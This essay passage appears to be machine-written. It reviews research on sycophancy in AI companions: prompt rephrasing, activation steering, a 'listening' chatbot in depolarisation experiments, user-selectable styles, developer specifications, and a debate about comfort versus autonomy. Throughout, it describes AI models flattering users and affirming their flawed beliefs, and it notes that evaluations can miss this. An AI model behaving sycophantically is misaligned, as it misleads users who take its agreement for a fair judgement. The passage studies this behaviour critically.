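Changing a companion's behaviour during use is quicker than retraining it. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that small changes in wording have a large effect on sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. Three models answered all of them, and two of the three graded the answers for sycophancy on a 15-point scale.

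Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements produced more, especially when they began with "I believe" or "I am convinced". The researchers then tried three ways of reducing it. The table uses their estimates to show how much each one cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with simply answering the statement.

| What the model did | Cut in the odds |
|---|---|
| Answered "without being sycophantic" | 46% |
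| Rephrased the statement as a question, then answered it | 62% |
| Answered a question that another model had made from the statement | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the answering model doesn't receive the user's belief and so can't agree with it. But the method also removes information a companion needs. If a model turned "I'm simply no good at this work" into a general question about competence, the woman would get a balanced answer to a question she hadn't asked, with no mention of her afternoon. Dubois and colleagues warn about this loss of empathy and suggest exceptions where people want reassurance. They tested only single messages written by a model, on questions without a correct answer, so they could not check whether the agreement was unwarranted.

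Simple instructions can still help in serious cases. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee mentions, telling the model not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. Instructions may help less when they go against the model's training, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues found with requests for honesty.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues changed models' internal processing instead. They suspected that models flatter people partly because they assume people want reassurance. When they asked models to describe what users wanted, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in answers about personal advice and conflicts. They then steered two Llama models towards or away from such assumptions, using a method similar to the one Kirk and colleagues used to vary warmth.

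Turning down the models' assumption that users wanted emotional support made their replies less validating. Quality fell only slightly, by at most about 10% on a general-purpose reward model, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered directly against sycophancy. But steering had only a small effect on whether the models accepted users' flawed premises, and weak, inconsistent effects on factual errors. The woman needs almost the reverse, because steering reduces the models' sympathy more than their acceptance of her mistaken belief. Steering the models towards users who wanted objectivity also made their replies vaguer, which the researchers had not expected.

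The same paper offers evidence that people want less reassurance from AI than models assume. Crowdworkers judged messages that implicitly asked for validation. When they thought of the message as addressed to a person, 94% said it called mainly for reassurance or comfort, compared with 58% when they imagined sending it to an AI.

However, one group said what the writer was *seeking* from another person, while the other said what they would *expect* from an AI. Someone can want comfort from an AI while expecting little. Even in the AI condition, most people expected reassurance or comfort, so designing a companion as if everyone wanted information would misjudge many of them.

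### Disagreement that people will return to

People may accept more disagreement if a companion expresses it well. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports the two political experiments with 1,035 Americans that Tech and Social Cohesion described. In both, people sent at least six messages to either a blunt chatbot, which avoided any sign of openness to their view, or a listening one, which acknowledged their view and asked questions. A comparison group chatted about firefighters.

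The blunt and listening chatbots made people's views less extreme about equally, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations compared with the firefighter group. But the listening chatbot left people feeling warmer towards those who disagreed with them (by 0.55 compared with the blunt one) and far more willing to talk to it again (by 1.35). With a difference of 1.35, a randomly chosen person who used the listening chatbot would be keener to return than one who used the blunt chatbot about 83% of the time.

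By comparison, approval increased people's desire to return by only about 0.3 standard deviations in the live chats that Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran. The experiments are too different to compare directly, since Hruschka and Appel made their blunt chatbot especially uninviting and didn't test one that agreed with people. Still, the result suggests that a company could reduce unwarranted agreement without losing as many users as it might fear.

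It also suggests that a developer could use ordinary approval ratings by having people compare only replies that reach the same verdict. The developer could then use those ratings to train the companion in how to express disagreement, and use a separate signal to train it in when to disagree.

The experiments do not show when a companion should disagree, because the chatbots opposed whatever view a person held, right or wrong. A companion that opposed a woman's plan to leave a violent husband could do serious harm. Hruschka and Appel warn that the same techniques could promote undemocratic views. In personal matters, a companion could link its challenges to what the user hopes to become, as partners do in the Michelangelo phenomenon.

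Hruschka and Appel measured the effects only straight after the chat, but in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), a chatbot's effect on political views lasted a month in the first of two trials. In the second, the chatbot was no more effective than paid human persuaders or a written text, though people enjoyed the conversations more.

### Letting users choose a style

Companies could also let users decide how agreeable their companion is. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, reported by Tech and Social Cohesion, 77% wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information. But it is easier to favour alternative viewpoints in general than to enjoy one about your own marriage. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, just over half picked the sycophantic version.

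Letting users choose would therefore probably leave most of them with an agreeable companion, and the default would matter even more than their tastes. Suppose only one user in five opens the settings, and 55% of those choose the agreeable style. Then 91% of users end up with that style if it is the default, and 11% if it isn't. If ordinary chatbots are already close to the agreeable style, as Hall and Hart's results suggest, many users have it without choosing it.

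The timing of people's choices also matters. Someone could decide while calm that her companion should ask for the other side of the story whenever she complains about her sister, and she could change her mind later. Companies could then learn from how many people kept the setting after it had annoyed them once.

### What developers say they aim for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

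In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to companions, in which OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it and help her think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision.

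Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's new Spec similar in substance to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases, and he regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling its models to love humanity. OpenAI also added guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. That guidance especially needs testing, because information about the user can make models more sycophantic.

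Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character than on rules. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to let people rely on it only where they would endorse doing so on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

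The models do not always meet these aims. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI updates its Model Spec") reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring other training methods. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 found less sycophancy about relationships than before, but still some.

Evaluations based on such documents can also miss sycophancy, so a companion could pass one and still tell people what they want to hear. *Confiding in AI*, a student thesis, applied OpenAI's Model Spec evaluation to 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The evaluation reliably caught replies that mishandled the crisis, but it was inconsistent when users were upset without being in immediate danger, and it almost never flagged sycophancy. The sample was small, and the thesis predates the October revision.

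### Who decides what is good for the user

One objection to all these remedies is that adults are entitled to choose comfort. Novelists don't have to prove that their readers are better adjusted a month later. A woman who wants to hear something kind after a bad day knows her own situation better than a company does, and the average harms that researchers have found are small. In March 2026, OpenAI defended its policy of having models follow users' instructions partly by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

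Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A companion trained to do what is good for people could easily end up avoiding whatever might embarrass its maker. Governments may not be better judges of what is good for people, though according to Tech and Social Cohesion, China has already finalised rules that require providers to address emotional dependency.

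This argument is a good defence of comfort but a weaker defence of sycophancy. Novel readers know they are reading fiction, whereas people in several experiments described sycophantic chatbots as objective. A man whose companion tells him that his brother was unreasonable may think he has received a fair judgement, in which case he has not knowingly chosen comfort over fairness. His brother, who may also be affected, has not chosen either. The company can't stay neutral, because it has to choose the companion's default behaviour and what to reward in training, and rewarding immediate approval is one of those choices.

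People who distrust momentary choices can also appeal to what users want. A user's choice at one in the morning after a quarrel is weak evidence of how she wants her companion to treat her in general. If the smoker whom Knox and colleagues describe asks a friend to hide his cigarettes, the friend doesn't overrule him by hiding them. On this view, a companion that withholds easy agreement can be doing what its user wants.

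The friend hid the cigarettes because the smoker asked him to, but a company that trains its companion on what users would want on reflection usually has to guess. Nothing a user does can prove the guess wrong, because if she asks for reassurance, the company can claim that she wouldn't want it on reflection. Reflection also doesn't necessarily make people's answers or choices wiser. People may give respectable answers in surveys, and some of Swann's participants chose a critic when they had extra time.

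A companion can avoid much of this guesswork by asking whether the woman wants an opinion or just wants to talk. The dispute is then mostly about what it should do when she hasn't said. The most defensible default is to acknowledge how she feels and endorse only what the evidence supports, because someone who came for comfort loses little that way. If she would rather have a pep talk, she can ask for one, and she will know that's what she is getting.
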